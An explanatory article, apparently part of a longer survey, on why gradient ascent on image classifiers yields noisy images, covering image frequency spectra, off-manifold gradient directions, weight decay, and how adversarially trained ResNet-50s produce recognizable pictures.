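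The slope of −2 is less informative than it looks, because the sum of components may produce most of it. Changing one cell of an r × r component changes about (224/r)² pixels at once, so a gradient step moves the coarse components much further than the fine ones. A wave with f cycles also fits only into components at least 2f cells wide. If the sum includes every resolution from 1 to 224, one can estimate how far a step moves each wave by adding up (224/r)² from r = 2f to r = 224. This gives about 32,100 for 1 cycle, 2,350 for 10 cycles and 28 for 100 cycles. Even a completely flat gradient would then produce an amplitude that falls by a factor of 14 between 1 and 10 cycles, compared with 10 in a photograph, and falls more steeply after that. (This ignores the tanh function and the smoothing from enlargement.)

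An image with a natural spectrum can still look unnatural, because the spectrum sets the strength of each frequency but leaves free the phases of the waves, which determine where they line up into edges and surfaces. Random noise with a 1/f² spectrum, for example, looks like clouds. Zhou and colleagues found artifacts with DINOv3 even though the method held every frequency to its natural strength.

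### Does taking a gradient amplify fine detail?

The balance of frequencies in photographs explains why a gradient that is flat across frequencies is harmful, but not why a network's gradient is so flat. One proposed answer is that differentiation favours high frequencies. The derivative of sin(ωx) is ω·cos(ωx), so differentiating a wave multiplies its amplitude by its frequency.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* builds on this fact. It treats the log-probability of a class as a function f of the pixel values and splits that function into waves. For the squared gradient, averaged over randomly perturbed copies of an image, it derives

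average of (∇f)² = 4π² ∫ ‖ω‖² · S(ω) · P(ω) dω

where S(ω) is the power of f at frequency ω and P(ω) depends on the perturbations. Without perturbations P is 1 everywhere, and the factor ‖ω‖² amplifies the high frequencies unchecked. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, P is exp(−8π²σ²‖ω‖²), which suppresses them. The noise in Direct Ascent Synthesis may help for this reason.

However, ω here describes how rapidly the network's output fluctuates as a pixel's brightness changes. It is not a spatial frequency, and the paper warns against confusing the two. Adding 0.01·sin(1000x) to the output, for example, never changes it by more than 0.01, but it changes the derivative by up to 10. This helps explain why gradients are large and erratic, but not why neighbouring pixels should have different derivatives. Such a fluctuation can also raise the output by at most 0.02, from trough to peak,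 so a search that drives a unit far beyond its normal range must be following a more persistent trend.

Differentiation treats all spatial frequencies equally. A linear unit's gradient is its weights, so if the weights vary smoothly over the image, the gradient does too. Krishnamachari and colleagues prove more generally that the Fourier transform of the input gradient is the gradient with respect to the image's waves, with no extra factor of spatial frequency. So if fine waves are strong in the gradient, it is because the network's output responds strongly to fine waves in the image.

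### How networks respond to each frequency

Yin and colleagues measured this response by adding a single wave, always with the same Euclidean norm, to test images and recording how often the network misclassified them. Standard networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, though for ImageNet they plotted only frequencies up to 31 cycles along each axis.

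The test compared waves of equal Euclidean length, the measure of distance that plain gradient ascent uses, so its result is relevant here. But the result doesn't mean that the networks rely more on fine detail than on coarse structure, because the fine waves were far stronger than the coarse ones relative to what photographs contain, and nothing like them appeared in the networks' training data.

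Fine detail can be very useful for classifying images. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on only the high frequencies of photographs, accuracy reached 50%, although people could see almost nothing in the pictures until the researchers increased the contrast. With only the lowest frequencies, which look like blobs of colour, accuracy was over 30%.

The usefulness of fine detail may explain the flat gradient. Suppose a coarse pattern with an amplitude of 100 and a fine pattern with an amplitude of 1 are equally reliable clues to a class. For both to contribute equally to the class score, the fine pattern needs a weight 100 times as large. In a linear unit, the weight is the derivative, so a network that makes full use of faint detail must be very sensitive to it. Gradient ascent exploits that sensitivity and can make the fine pattern stronger than it is in photographs.

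On larger photographs, though, a network can be almost as accurate without most of this sensitivity. Krishnamachari and colleagues added a training penalty on the share of the gradient's power outside the low frequencies. The penalty lowered accuracy only from 84.6% to 84.4% on 25 ImageNet classes, but from 94.9% to 87.1% on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. So, at least for the ImageNet classes, the need for accuracy doesn't fully explain why ordinary training produces networks that respond to fine detail.

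### Narrow filters

Many settings of the weights can fit the same training data, and the architecture influences which one training finds. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue that the narrow filters of convolutional networks push training towards weights that are sensitive to high frequencies.

The paper's argument rests on the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, which implies that a filter that covers only a few pixels must respond to many frequencies. For example, a filter that averages three neighbouring pixels in a row of 32 passes 99% of a wave with one cycle, 95% of a wave with two, and 33% of the finest wave, with its sign reversed. A filter as wide as the row can pass one frequency and block all the others. For linear convolutional networks, the paper gives a proof that making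 the filters narrower shifts the network's overall weights towards high frequencies.

In tests on greyscale CIFAR-10 images with filters from 3 to 32 pixels wide, narrower filters led to a larger share of high frequencies in the learned weights. The difference was greater with three hidden layers than with one. The effect also depended on sharing filters across the image, as a convolution does. When each position had its own filters, high frequencies played a smaller part.

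In another experiment, every CIFAR-10 image in the training and test sets contained an added pattern specific to its class, so that a network could classify the images by the pattern alone. All the linear networks reached at least 99% accuracy when the pattern had low frequencies. With a high-frequency pattern, a network with three hidden layers and narrow filters reached 98.5%, while one with full-width filters reached 41.0%, about the same as without the pattern. A network with narrow filters but no weight sharing reached 54.7%. This is fairly direct evidence that narrow, shared filters make fine patterns easier to learn.

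A later journal version, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), extended the comparison to networks trained on ImageNet. Adversarial changes had the highest frequencies for purely convolutional networks and lower ones for vision transformers, especially those with large patches. However, Krishnamachari and colleagues found that an ImageNet transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while a ResNet18's sensitivity declined at high frequencies. The two teams used different measures and models, so the comparison between architectures isn't settled.

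Wider filters don't make a network hard to fool. In the 2020 experiments, attacks succeeded on at least 99.7% of the images for every architecture, including the transformers, so the attacks used coarser patterns. The explanation also concerns what a network learns, so it can't account for Muzellec and colleagues' finding that an untrained ResNet50 has nearly the same frequency profile as a trained one.

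### The influence of the dataset

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argue that adversarial changes are not inherently high-frequency. They attacked ResNet-18 networks and measured which frequencies in the adversarial change most influenced the largest logit. These were mostly high for CIFAR-10, but low to middle for ImageNet and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). The pattern was the same for the VGG-16 architecture, for ImageNet pictures shrunk to smaller sizes, and for attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change.

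They also trained networks on images after randomly removing 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Removing nearly all of the highest quarter made almost no difference except on CIFAR-10. The frequencies that matter to an attack are therefore roughly those useful for the task.

This seems to contradict the fine-grained noise that gradient ascent produces with ImageNet networks, but much of the conflict comes from the word "low". Maiya and colleagues sorted frequencies into the 64 patterns of an 8 × 8 pixel block, as JPEG compression does. Apart from the block's average brightness, the slowest pattern completes half a cycle in 8 pixels, or 14 cycles across a 224-pixel image. The lower half of their scale includes patterns with up to 98 cycles. A "low-frequency" change in this sense can still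 look like fine noise on a full-sized image, and most of it can lie well above the frequencies that dominate a photograph.

Later measurements support the idea that the dataset influences which frequencies dominate. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained the same architecture, ResNet50, on several datasets, and the gradient was strongest at high frequencies for CIFAR-10 and at low frequencies for SVHN, a collection of house numbers. They summed the gradient over rings of frequencies, which exaggerates the high ones, so the CIFAR-10 gradient might be nearly even across frequencies. Caro and colleagues found that architecture matters too. When they compared architectures on the same data, narrow, shared filters led to higher frequencies on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits contain little useful fine detail. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding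 and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) likewise concludes that the frequencies of adversarial changes depend on both the dataset and the network.

All of these measurements come from gradients or adversarial changes on photographs, not from finished activation-maximization images. The networks that Krishnamachari and colleagues trained with a penalty on higher frequencies would allow a more direct test. Adversarial changes against these networks shifted to the frequencies that the penalty had spared. If optimized images are fine-grained because networks are sensitive to fine detail, maximizing a class score in one of these networks should give a much smoother image, even without regularization. People might still not recognize anything in it, because a smooth pattern can also be meaningless.

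## What are off-manifold directions, and why does the gradient point along them?

Frequency alone doesn't separate the image changes that people recognize from those they don't, because a smooth pattern can be as meaningless as static. Many researchers instead ask whether a small change to a photograph produces an image that could also be a photograph. Training data contain many changes of this kind and hardly any others, so training does little to control how a network responds to other changes.

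### Splitting a gradient in two

Suppose images have only three pixels, and the second and third pixels are equal in every photograph. All photographs then lie in a plane in three-dimensional pixel space. Brightening the first pixel keeps an image in the plane, and so does brightening the other two by the same amount. The direction (0, 1, −1), which brightens the second pixel and darkens the third, leads out of the plane at right angles.

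For real photographs, the plane becomes a curved surface with more dimensions, which researchers call the data manifold. The tangent space at an image is the flat space that touches the manifold there. It contains the small changes that lead to other natural images, such as a change in lighting or a turn of the head. Directions at right angles to the tangent space are off-manifold.

Any gradient is the sum of an on-manifold part, which lies in the tangent space, and an off-manifold part, which is at right angles to it. If a unit's input gradient in the three-pixel example is (1, 3, −1), averaging the last two values gives the on-manifold part, (1, 1, 1), and leaves (0, 2, −2) as the off-manifold part. Their squared lengths are 3 and 8, so 8/11, or 73%, of a gradient ascent step's squared length is in a direction in which photographs never vary. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which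 Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, write the same split for any number of dimensions as P∇f and (I − P)∇f, where P is the matrix that projects onto the tangent space.

The manifold of photographs seems to have few dimensions compared with pixel space. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, estimated the number for several datasets with three standard methods:

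| Images | Values per image | Local PCA | Maximum likelihood | Two nearest neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST digits | 784 | 38 | 13.4 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 27.7 | 31.7 |
| ImageNet dogs and churches, 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 12 | 20.9 | 28.9 |
| the same, 320 × 320 | 307,200 | 12 | 22.8 | 31.3 |

These estimates are rough. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports values from about 8 to 85 for images of the digit 1 alone, depending on the method.

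The image manifold has so many fewer dimensions than pixel space that nearly every direction is off-manifold. A random vector in d dimensions has about √(k/d) of its length in a k-dimensional subspace. With k = 30 for the manifold and d = 150,528 for pixel space, that is 1.4% of its length and 0.02% of its squared length. A gradient therefore points off the manifold unless training turns it towards the tangent space.

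### Estimating the tangent space

Nobody has a formula for the manifold of photographs, so researchers usually approximate it with an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into k numbers and a decoder network rebuilds the image from them. Slightly changing each number in turn shifts the rebuilt image in some direction in pixel space, and the k resulting directions span the estimated tangent space. Projecting the gradient onto this space gives its on-manifold part.

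The result is exact only for images that the decoder produces, so Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) trained their classifiers on such images in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*. Their decoder produced each 32 × 32 pixel digit from only 10 numbers. For CIFAR-10, they used 144 numbers and replaced each photograph with its reconstruction.

The choice of k also affects which changes count as off-manifold. If k is too small, the decoder loses real detail such as fur, so changes to the fur count as off-manifold. If k is close to the number of pixel values, almost every change counts as on-manifold. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) uses the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, which describes a 224 × 224 image with 3,136 numbers, about a hundred times the dimension estimates for dogs and churches.

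In the digit network of Bordt and colleagues, the gradient had on average 31% of its length in the tangent space, compared with 10% for a random vector. In 600 comparisons of the gradient's on-manifold and off-manifold parts, participants picked the on-manifold part as more structured 580 times and never picked the off-manifold part. This result reflects the tangent space more than the network, because random vectors projected onto the tangent space also look structured.

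### What training leaves untouched

A linear unit, a(x) = w·x, shows how an off-manifold gradient can arise. The derivative of w·x with respect to w is x, so the derivative of the training loss for one image is some number c times x. Each training step with step size η therefore changes the weights like this:

w ← w − η·c·x

If all training images lie in a subspace, every weight update lies in that subspace too. In the three-pixel example, each update changes the second and third weights by the same amount, so if their random starting values differ by 0.4, that difference remains throughout training.

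The trained weights thus consist of a learned part inside the subspace and a leftover part perpendicular to it. The leftover part keeps its random initial value and does not affect the unit's output for any photograph, so neither training nor testing reveals it.

Gradient ascent does reveal the leftover part of the weights. The input gradient of a linear unit is its weight vector w, so T steps of size ε change the image by T·ε·w. If the learned and leftover parts of w both have a length of 1, the squared length of w is 2, and half of the squared length of the image change lies in directions along which the data never vary. Those directions also account for half of the rise in the unit's value. The leftover weights are independent random numbers, so this half of the change looks like static.

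A common way to initialize a network gives each of the d weights a variance of 1/d, so the weight vector has a length of about 1. If photographs occupied 30 of 150,528 dimensions, 99.98% of the vector's initial squared length would lie in the other dimensions. The amount of noise depends on how long the learned part of the vector grows compared with this leftover part. If the learned part were seven times as long, the leftover part would account for only 2% of the squared length of the change to the image.

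*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that the data hardly constrain the off-manifold gradient. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network to keep its outputs on the training images while making its gradient maps look like the number 42. This also worked on test images, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. When they removed the estimated off-manifold part of the gradients, the maps of the original and retrained networks looked similar again, and less noisy than before. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training makes the off-manifold part large.

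Weight decay should make the leftover part small. It is a penalty on the squared length of the weights, and it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each training step, where λ is its strength. New updates keep replenishing the learned part, while the leftover part only shrinks, to (1 − ηλ)^T of its length after T steps. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, each step multiplies it by 0.99999. After 450,000 steps, which is about 90 passes through ImageNet in batches of 256, 1.1% of its length remains. (In practice, researchers usually lower the step size during training, which slows the decay, and use momentum, which speeds it up about tenfold.)

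If the learned part still has length 1, the leftover part then accounts for about 0.01% of the squared image change. Researchers often train standard ImageNet networks with about this much weight decay, yet activation maximization on these networks still produces noise. Untouched initial weights are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the noise.

### Two-layer networks

In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) extended the linear argument to networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons. They assumed that the data lie exactly in a linear subspace, which leaves ℓ of the d input dimensions unused, and that training changes only the first layer's weights. As in the linear case, each neuron's weights along the unused dimensions keep their initial values.

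They proved that at any point in the subspace, the part of the input gradient along the unused dimensions very probably has a length of at least

√(k·ℓ / (2·m·d))

where k is the number of neurons that are active there. If half of the neurons are active and nearly all dimensions are unused, this is about 0.5. That is large, because an image with values around 1 has a length of about √d, or 388 for 150,528 values, while the network's output for the images nearest the class boundary grows only about as fast as a power of log d. A change much shorter than the image itself could therefore flip the label.

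A large gradient doesn't guarantee that moving along it will flip the label, since ReLUs may switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore also proved that moving in one fixed direction outside the subspace can flip the label of any point in it, though the distance depends on the point. This proof requires far more unused dimensions than neurons. With 150,528 inputs, it covers networks of only about 200 neurons. The fixed direction also isn't the gradient, so the result about large gradients matters more for activation maximization.

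Smaller initial weights shrink the off-subspace gradient proportionally, and weight decay multiplies it by (1 − ηλ)^T, as in the linear case. Melamed and colleagues tested the effect of initialization on three-layer networks, using random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions and MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Shrinking the first layer's initial weights made the networks harder to fool with unrestricted input changes or changes outside the subspace, but had almost no effect on how easily changes inside the subspace fooled them.

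These experiments confirm the mechanism when its main assumption holds, which is that the data lie in a subspace. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem and convolutional networks for future work.

### Why weight decay doesn't remove the noise

Haldar and colleagues doubt that leftover weights matter much even without weight decay, and they attribute the off-manifold weights to training itself. The usual classification losses never quite reach zero, so the learned weights keep growing as training continues, and the leftover weights' share of the gradient tends towards zero.

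One model of the data has several clusters, each with a class label. Examples within a cluster vary in only a few dimensions, and each cluster has its own small random offset in every other dimension. Suppose one scattered set of pixels is always 1% brighter in dog photographs than in church photographs. Similar dog photographs don't differ in this pattern, so it is off-manifold. But the training updates contain the pattern because it distinguishes dogs from churches, and weight decay doesn't remove weights that training keeps restoring.

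For two-layer ReLU networks trained to convergence on such data, Haldar and colleagues proved that as the number of unused dimensions grows, an ever smaller change per pixel flips the label. The Euclidean length of the whole change levels off instead of shrinking to zero. In simulations, smaller initial weights or weight decay made the networks only slightly more robust.

The offsets in this model identify the class, like the ten thousand weak clues in the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues. The explanation based on off-manifold directions and the one based on faint but useful patterns therefore describe the same cause.

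Haldar and colleagues also surrounded MNIST digits with a grey border that was identical in every image, so it gave no clue to the digit. Wider borders still made a convolutional network easier to fool with changes of the same Euclidean length, probably because the network applies the same filters to the border as to the digit. The filters learned to respond to strokes, so they also respond to changes in the border, although the border never changed during training. Weight decay can't remove this response without removing the filters that recognize digits. A densely connected network, however, has separate weights for each border pixel.

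The manifold's curvature is another reason the gradient can point along off-manifold directions. The points of a circle drawn on a sheet of paper form a one-dimensional manifold, but together they span the whole sheet. At any point on the circle, the direction away from the centre is off-manifold, yet training updates can include it. Weight decay removes weight components only along directions that no training image contains. ImageNet has over a million photographs in 150,528 dimensions, so there may be no such directions.

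Changes in the gradient during training also suggest that leftover weights explain at most part of why it points off the manifold. At initialization, the gradient in Bordt and colleagues' digit network was no better aligned with the tangent space than a random vector. It turned towards the tangent space early in training, then away again as the network fitted the labels more closely. Leftover weights don't grow, so they can't explain the later turn.

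Experiments that vary image resolution give less clear evidence. Haldar and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks to tell dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels. The networks became easier to fool as the resolution rose, while the estimated dimension of the data stayed almost the same. But the experiment limited how much each pixel could change, so an attacker had more pixels to change at higher resolutions, and the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues predicts the same trend. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found that networks became easier to fool at higher resolutions across many datasets and architectures, but does not settle whether this comes from the geometry of the data or from the networks.

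### The spread of optimized images

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) applied the dimension argument to a search nearly the same as unregularized activation maximization. They started from random noise, followed the gradient of a class's log-probability, kept pixel values between 0 and 1, and stopped when the probability passed 90%. They then measured how many dimensions the finished images of one class filled.

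The main measure was the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance of the images along one principal direction. If the variance is equal in n directions and zero in the rest, the ratio is n. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. For a CLIP transformer, it was over 135,000, whether the caption described a bedroom or was a string of random letters.

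Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the region a network confidently assigns to a class fills almost all of pixel space, so that any image is close to it. This fits with how easily gradient ascent finds fooling images. But their measurements reveal less about the gradient than they appear to, because the starting noise already varies equally in every dimension. If the search changes the noise only a little before it stops, the finished images will have nearly as many dimensions as the noise had. With a linear unit, every search would add the same pattern, so the changes would lie along a single direction, yet the finished images could still span thousands of dimensions. Subtracting the starting noise from each finished image and measuring the dimension of the differences would show how many directions the gradient uses.

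### Errors on the manifold

Networks also make adversarial errors on inputs that lie on the manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Every point on either sphere is a valid example, and the only off-manifold direction is towards or away from the centre. After 50 million training examples, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet a gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. By comparison, no two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were closer than 1.25.

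So adversarial examples don't require many unused dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues proved that on these spheres, any classifier with a fixed error rate must have errors close to most points when the dimension is high. They were cautious about extending this to real images. On MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical set that contained 1% of the data and was on average 6.59 away from an image. The nearest errors of a real network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away, so the geometry of the digits alone doesn't force errors to be that close. Their search also found no errors on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, and most estimates of the intrinsic dimension of photographs are below 100.

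Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, compared both kinds of adversarial example on images. For one dataset, they randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated letters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew the manifold exactly. They made ordinary adversarial examples and found that the nearest point on the manifold to each was almost always the original letter, so the change was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. They trained their convolutional networks with weight decay.

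They then searched on the manifold by changing the settings that generate a letter, or the numbers that a decoder turns into a picture. This also produced errors, but these were much harder to find. The changes made visual sense, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, while the ordinary adversarial changes looked like random noise.

These results refute the idea that all adversarial examples lie off the manifold. They are less of a problem for the off-manifold explanation of noise in activation maximization, because errors on the manifold look like data rather than noise. However, the right angles that Stutz and colleagues found are weaker evidence than they seem. The letter transformations have only a handful of settings, so even a random change to the 784 pixels would be nearly at right angles to the manifold.

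### Is there really one manifold?

A mathematical manifold has the same number of dimensions everywhere and no branching points, and photographs may not meet these conditions. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) reports that common image datasets look more like several disconnected manifolds of different dimensions. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) summarizes this as images of one class lying together, with gaps between classes. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) objects to using "manifold" to mean low-dimensional, because three lines meeting in a Y are low-dimensional without being a manifold, and a sphere with 999,999 dimensions is still a manifold.

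The explanation of the noise can still hold despite these objections, because it mainly requires that each photograph can change in few ways and remain a photograph. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* accepts this much. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) calls even the low-dimensional hypothesis controversial, but cites a good deal of evidence for it.

A greater difficulty is that the variation in photographs fades out gradually. Melamed and colleagues calculated that 98 straight directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 216 account for 95%. The last 5% is spread over the other 2,856 directions, where the images still vary slightly. Any division into on- and off-manifold parts therefore depends on how much variation we choose to ignore, and the proof that weights stay exactly at their initial values no longer applies.

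Gradient descent can be slow to correct weights along directions in which the data vary little. Suppose a linear unit learns by gradient descent on its squared error, and the data vary independently along each direction. Each step closes a fraction η·v of the gap between a weight and its best value, where η is the learning rate and v is the variance along that weight's direction. With η = 0.01 and v = 1, training closes 99.996% of the gap in 1,000 steps. With v = 0.0001, it closes only 0.1%. Random initial weights therefore persist longest where the data vary least, unless weight decay removes them first.

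### Off-manifold is not the same as high-frequency

Fine detail is so weak in photographs that the directions in which they vary least are mostly fine-grained. The off-manifold direction in the three-pixel example, (0, 1, −1), is also fine-grained because it alternates between neighbouring pixels. Bordt and colleagues increased the overlap between off-manifold and fine-grained directions when they smoothly enlarged their digits from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 pixels. The manifold kept its 10 dimensions, but pixel space gained tens of thousands of directions, most of them finer than anything in the enlarged digits, and the share of the gradient in the tangent space fell.

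Still, a change can be high-frequency or off-manifold without being both. Shifting a sharp photograph of a zebra by one pixel alters it along the edge of every stripe, so the change contains many high frequencies, but the result is another photograph. Evenly brightening the grey border around one of Haldar and colleagues' digits is smooth but off-manifold, because the border had the same brightness in every training image. Filtering out high frequencies during the search would suppress some of the change to the zebra photograph and leave the brighter border almost untouched.

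## What do adversarially trained networks show under the same procedure?

Adversarial training changes how a network learns, but the architecture, the dataset and the search procedure can stay the same. If plain gradient ascent on an adversarially trained network produces recognizable pictures, then the factors that stayed the same are not enough to cause the noise.

### Training on the worst nearby image

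Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ so that the loss L(x, y; θ) is small on average over the training images x and their labels y. Adversarial training replaces the loss at each image with the worst loss in a small ball around it:

minimize over θ the average of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r ]

where r is the radius of the ball. The two parts alternate. The inner step keeps the weights fixed, starts from a random point in the ball, and moves the image uphill on the loss for a few steps, pulling it back whenever it leaves the ball. (The method is called projected gradient descent, or PGD, even when it climbs.) The outer step then updates the weights once to lower the loss on the changed images, which keep their original labels. The new weights have different weak points, so the inner step starts again for the next batch. With seven inner steps, each update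 of the weights takes about eight forward and backward passes instead of one.

A common radius for images of 224 × 224 pixels is 3. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, shifts each value by 0.0077, or about two of the 255 brightness steps.

### The first recognizable gradients

In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues displayed the input gradient of the loss for networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. The gradients looked like noise for standard networks, but followed edges and other visible features of the object for adversarially trained ones. The researchers processed the gradients only by clipping extreme values and rescaling the rest for display.

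They also followed the gradient much further than during training, raising the loss for a Restricted ImageNet test photograph while allowing a total change of 40. One of the networks had trained with a radius of only 1. The result looked like a noisy version of the same photograph with a standard network, but often looked like an example of a different class with robust networks.

Tsipras and colleagues were the first to observe this in adversarially trained networks, but they credit Ross and Doshi-Velez with a similar earlier observation in networks trained ordinarily with an added penalty on the input gradient. The penalty also made the gradients easier for people to interpret, and it made adversarial examples for digits and other characters resemble their target class.

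### Maximizing units in a robust ResNet-50

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested activation maximization itself. They trained ResNet-50 networks adversarially with a radius of 3.0, using seven inner steps of size 0.5, and compared them with standard networks. The attacks behind the last column of this table could also change an image by up to 3.0:

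| Network | Dataset | Accuracy, unchanged images | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Restricted ImageNet | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Restricted ImageNet | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.90% | 35.16% |

They maximized units in the last layer before the class scores, which they call the representation. The search took 200 steps of size 1, with no penalty, random transformation or special parameterization. It was nominally limited to a distance of 1,000 from the starting image, but two images with values between 0 and 1 can be at most √150,528, or about 388, apart, so the limit never applied.

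With the standard network, the search easily raised the unit's value, but the images looked meaningless. Many still resembled the starting image, and others contained abstract patterns that were hard to make out. With the robust network, recognizable features appeared whether the search started from noise or from a photograph, and a given unit produced the same feature from different starts. For two randomly chosen units, the team also started the search from plain grey, and each resulting image showed the same feature as the test photographs that activated the unit most.

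One unit added stripes to whatever photograph the search started from, and another added red limbs. To preserve the rest of the photograph, the team stopped the search as soon as the chosen unit's value was the highest in the layer.

The robust network's images were also clearer than regularized images from a standard network. The team regularized VGG16's images with random shifts and rotations. VGG16 gave the best-looking results of the standard networks they considered, but its images were still much harder to interpret than the robust network's. So removing the noise from a standard network's images does not always leave a clear picture. Olah and colleagues had already noticed in 2017 that neurons in this layer of GoogLeNet don't seem to represent particularly meaningful ideas.

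In a second set of experiments, Engstrom and colleagues looked for an image x′ with nearly the same representation R as a target photograph:

minimize ‖R(x′) − R(target)‖ over x′

This search, called inversion, ran for up to 10,000 steps. With a standard network, an image could match the target's representation almost exactly while still looking like the unrelated photograph it started from. Inverting a robust network produced an image that looked like the target, even when the search began with noise or the target belonged to a class absent from the network's training data.

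They then limited how far the image could move from its starting point. A small distance was enough to bring the standard network's representation close to the target's, but the robust network's could not come close until the limit was far larger than the training radius of 3.0. Adversarial training uses only images within 3.0 of a photograph, so its influence extends well beyond the region it trains on, although nothing in the training objective guarantees this.

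The researchers judged the pictures by eye and showed examples, many of them for randomly chosen units. Judging by eye seems acceptable because the difference is so large, but it doesn't establish how reliably other people would recognize what is in the pictures.

### Same layers, different weights

The standard and robust networks are both ResNet-50s, so they have the same strides, max pooling and narrow filters. On Restricted ImageNet they were also trained with the same number of passes through the data, batch size, learning-rate schedule and weight decay. (On full ImageNet the networks are less closely matched, because the standard one was ready-made.) Strides and pooling therefore can't produce the noise by themselves. Neither can the number of pixels, the use of ReLUs, or the fact that gradient ascent treats coarse and fine waves of equal amplitude as equally large changes, since all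 of these are present in the robust network too.

The architecture still plays a part. The checkerboards that Herdt and colleagues measured are also present in a robust network, but recognizable content outweighs them in the finished image.

Muzellec and colleagues found that ordinary training barely changes a ResNet50's frequency profile. The architecture may therefore produce a fine-grained gradient before any training, which adversarial training then changes. A simple check would be to measure the frequency profile of a robust ResNet50 layer by layer in the same way.

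### Pictures of whole classes

*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used an adversarially trained network to generate images of chosen classes, maximizing the class probability by gradient ascent on the pixels. For ImageNet, the search took 60 steps of size 1 and could move a distance of at most 40 from its starting image. The network was only 45% accurate, but randomly selected results were varied and looked fairly realistic.

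To get a different picture each time, they drew the starting images from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the photographs of the class. They shrank the photographs by a factor of four, computed the mean and covariance of the pixel values, drew a random image from the resulting distribution, and enlarged it. The result is a blur with roughly the colours and layout of the class.

They scored the pictures with two standard measures, both of which use a separate classifier called Inception. The Inception Score is

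exp( average over images x of Σ p(c|x) · log [ p(c|x) / p(c) ] )

where p(c|x) is the probability that Inception gives class c for image x, p(c) is the average of these probabilities over all images, and the sum runs over the classes. The score is high if Inception is confident about each picture and the pictures cover many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) instead compares the mean and covariance of Inception's hidden activity for generated pictures with those for real photographs, so lower is better.

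On ImageNet, the robust classifier's pictures had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, the leading image generator at the time, and 331.9 for real photographs. But their FID was 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4. The pictures differed slightly in size, at 224 and 256 pixels. On CIFAR-10, the robust classifier's Inception Score was 7.5, lower than BigGAN's 9.22.

Santurkar and colleagues explain the disagreement by noting that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples. These often transfer to other networks, so Inception classifies the pictures with high confidence, which raises their Inception Score. BigGAN was trained to make pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones, which favours a low FID.

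The Inception Score is therefore poor evidence that the pictures are recognizable. A thousand images of static would get the maximum score of 1,000 if Inception assigned each to a different class with certainty. The pictures themselves are better evidence, and the FID shows that they still differ considerably from photographs.

The team also trained a robust classifier to tell horses from zebras, limiting the change to each pixel value instead of the total length of the change. It failed to turn zebras into plausible horses, apparently because it associated horses with blue sky. Images made with a robust network can therefore reveal shortcuts the network has learned, which is the purpose of activation maximization.

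### How far are these images free of priors?

Both teams stress that they add no model of natural images to the search. But Santurkar and colleagues start from images that already contain the typical colours and layout of the class. A change of 40 spread over a whole image is about 0.1 per value on a scale from 0 to 1, so much of the coarse layout in the finished picture could come from the starting image. Engstrom and colleagues produced recognizable features from noise and plain grey, so a starting image that already resembles the class isn't necessary.

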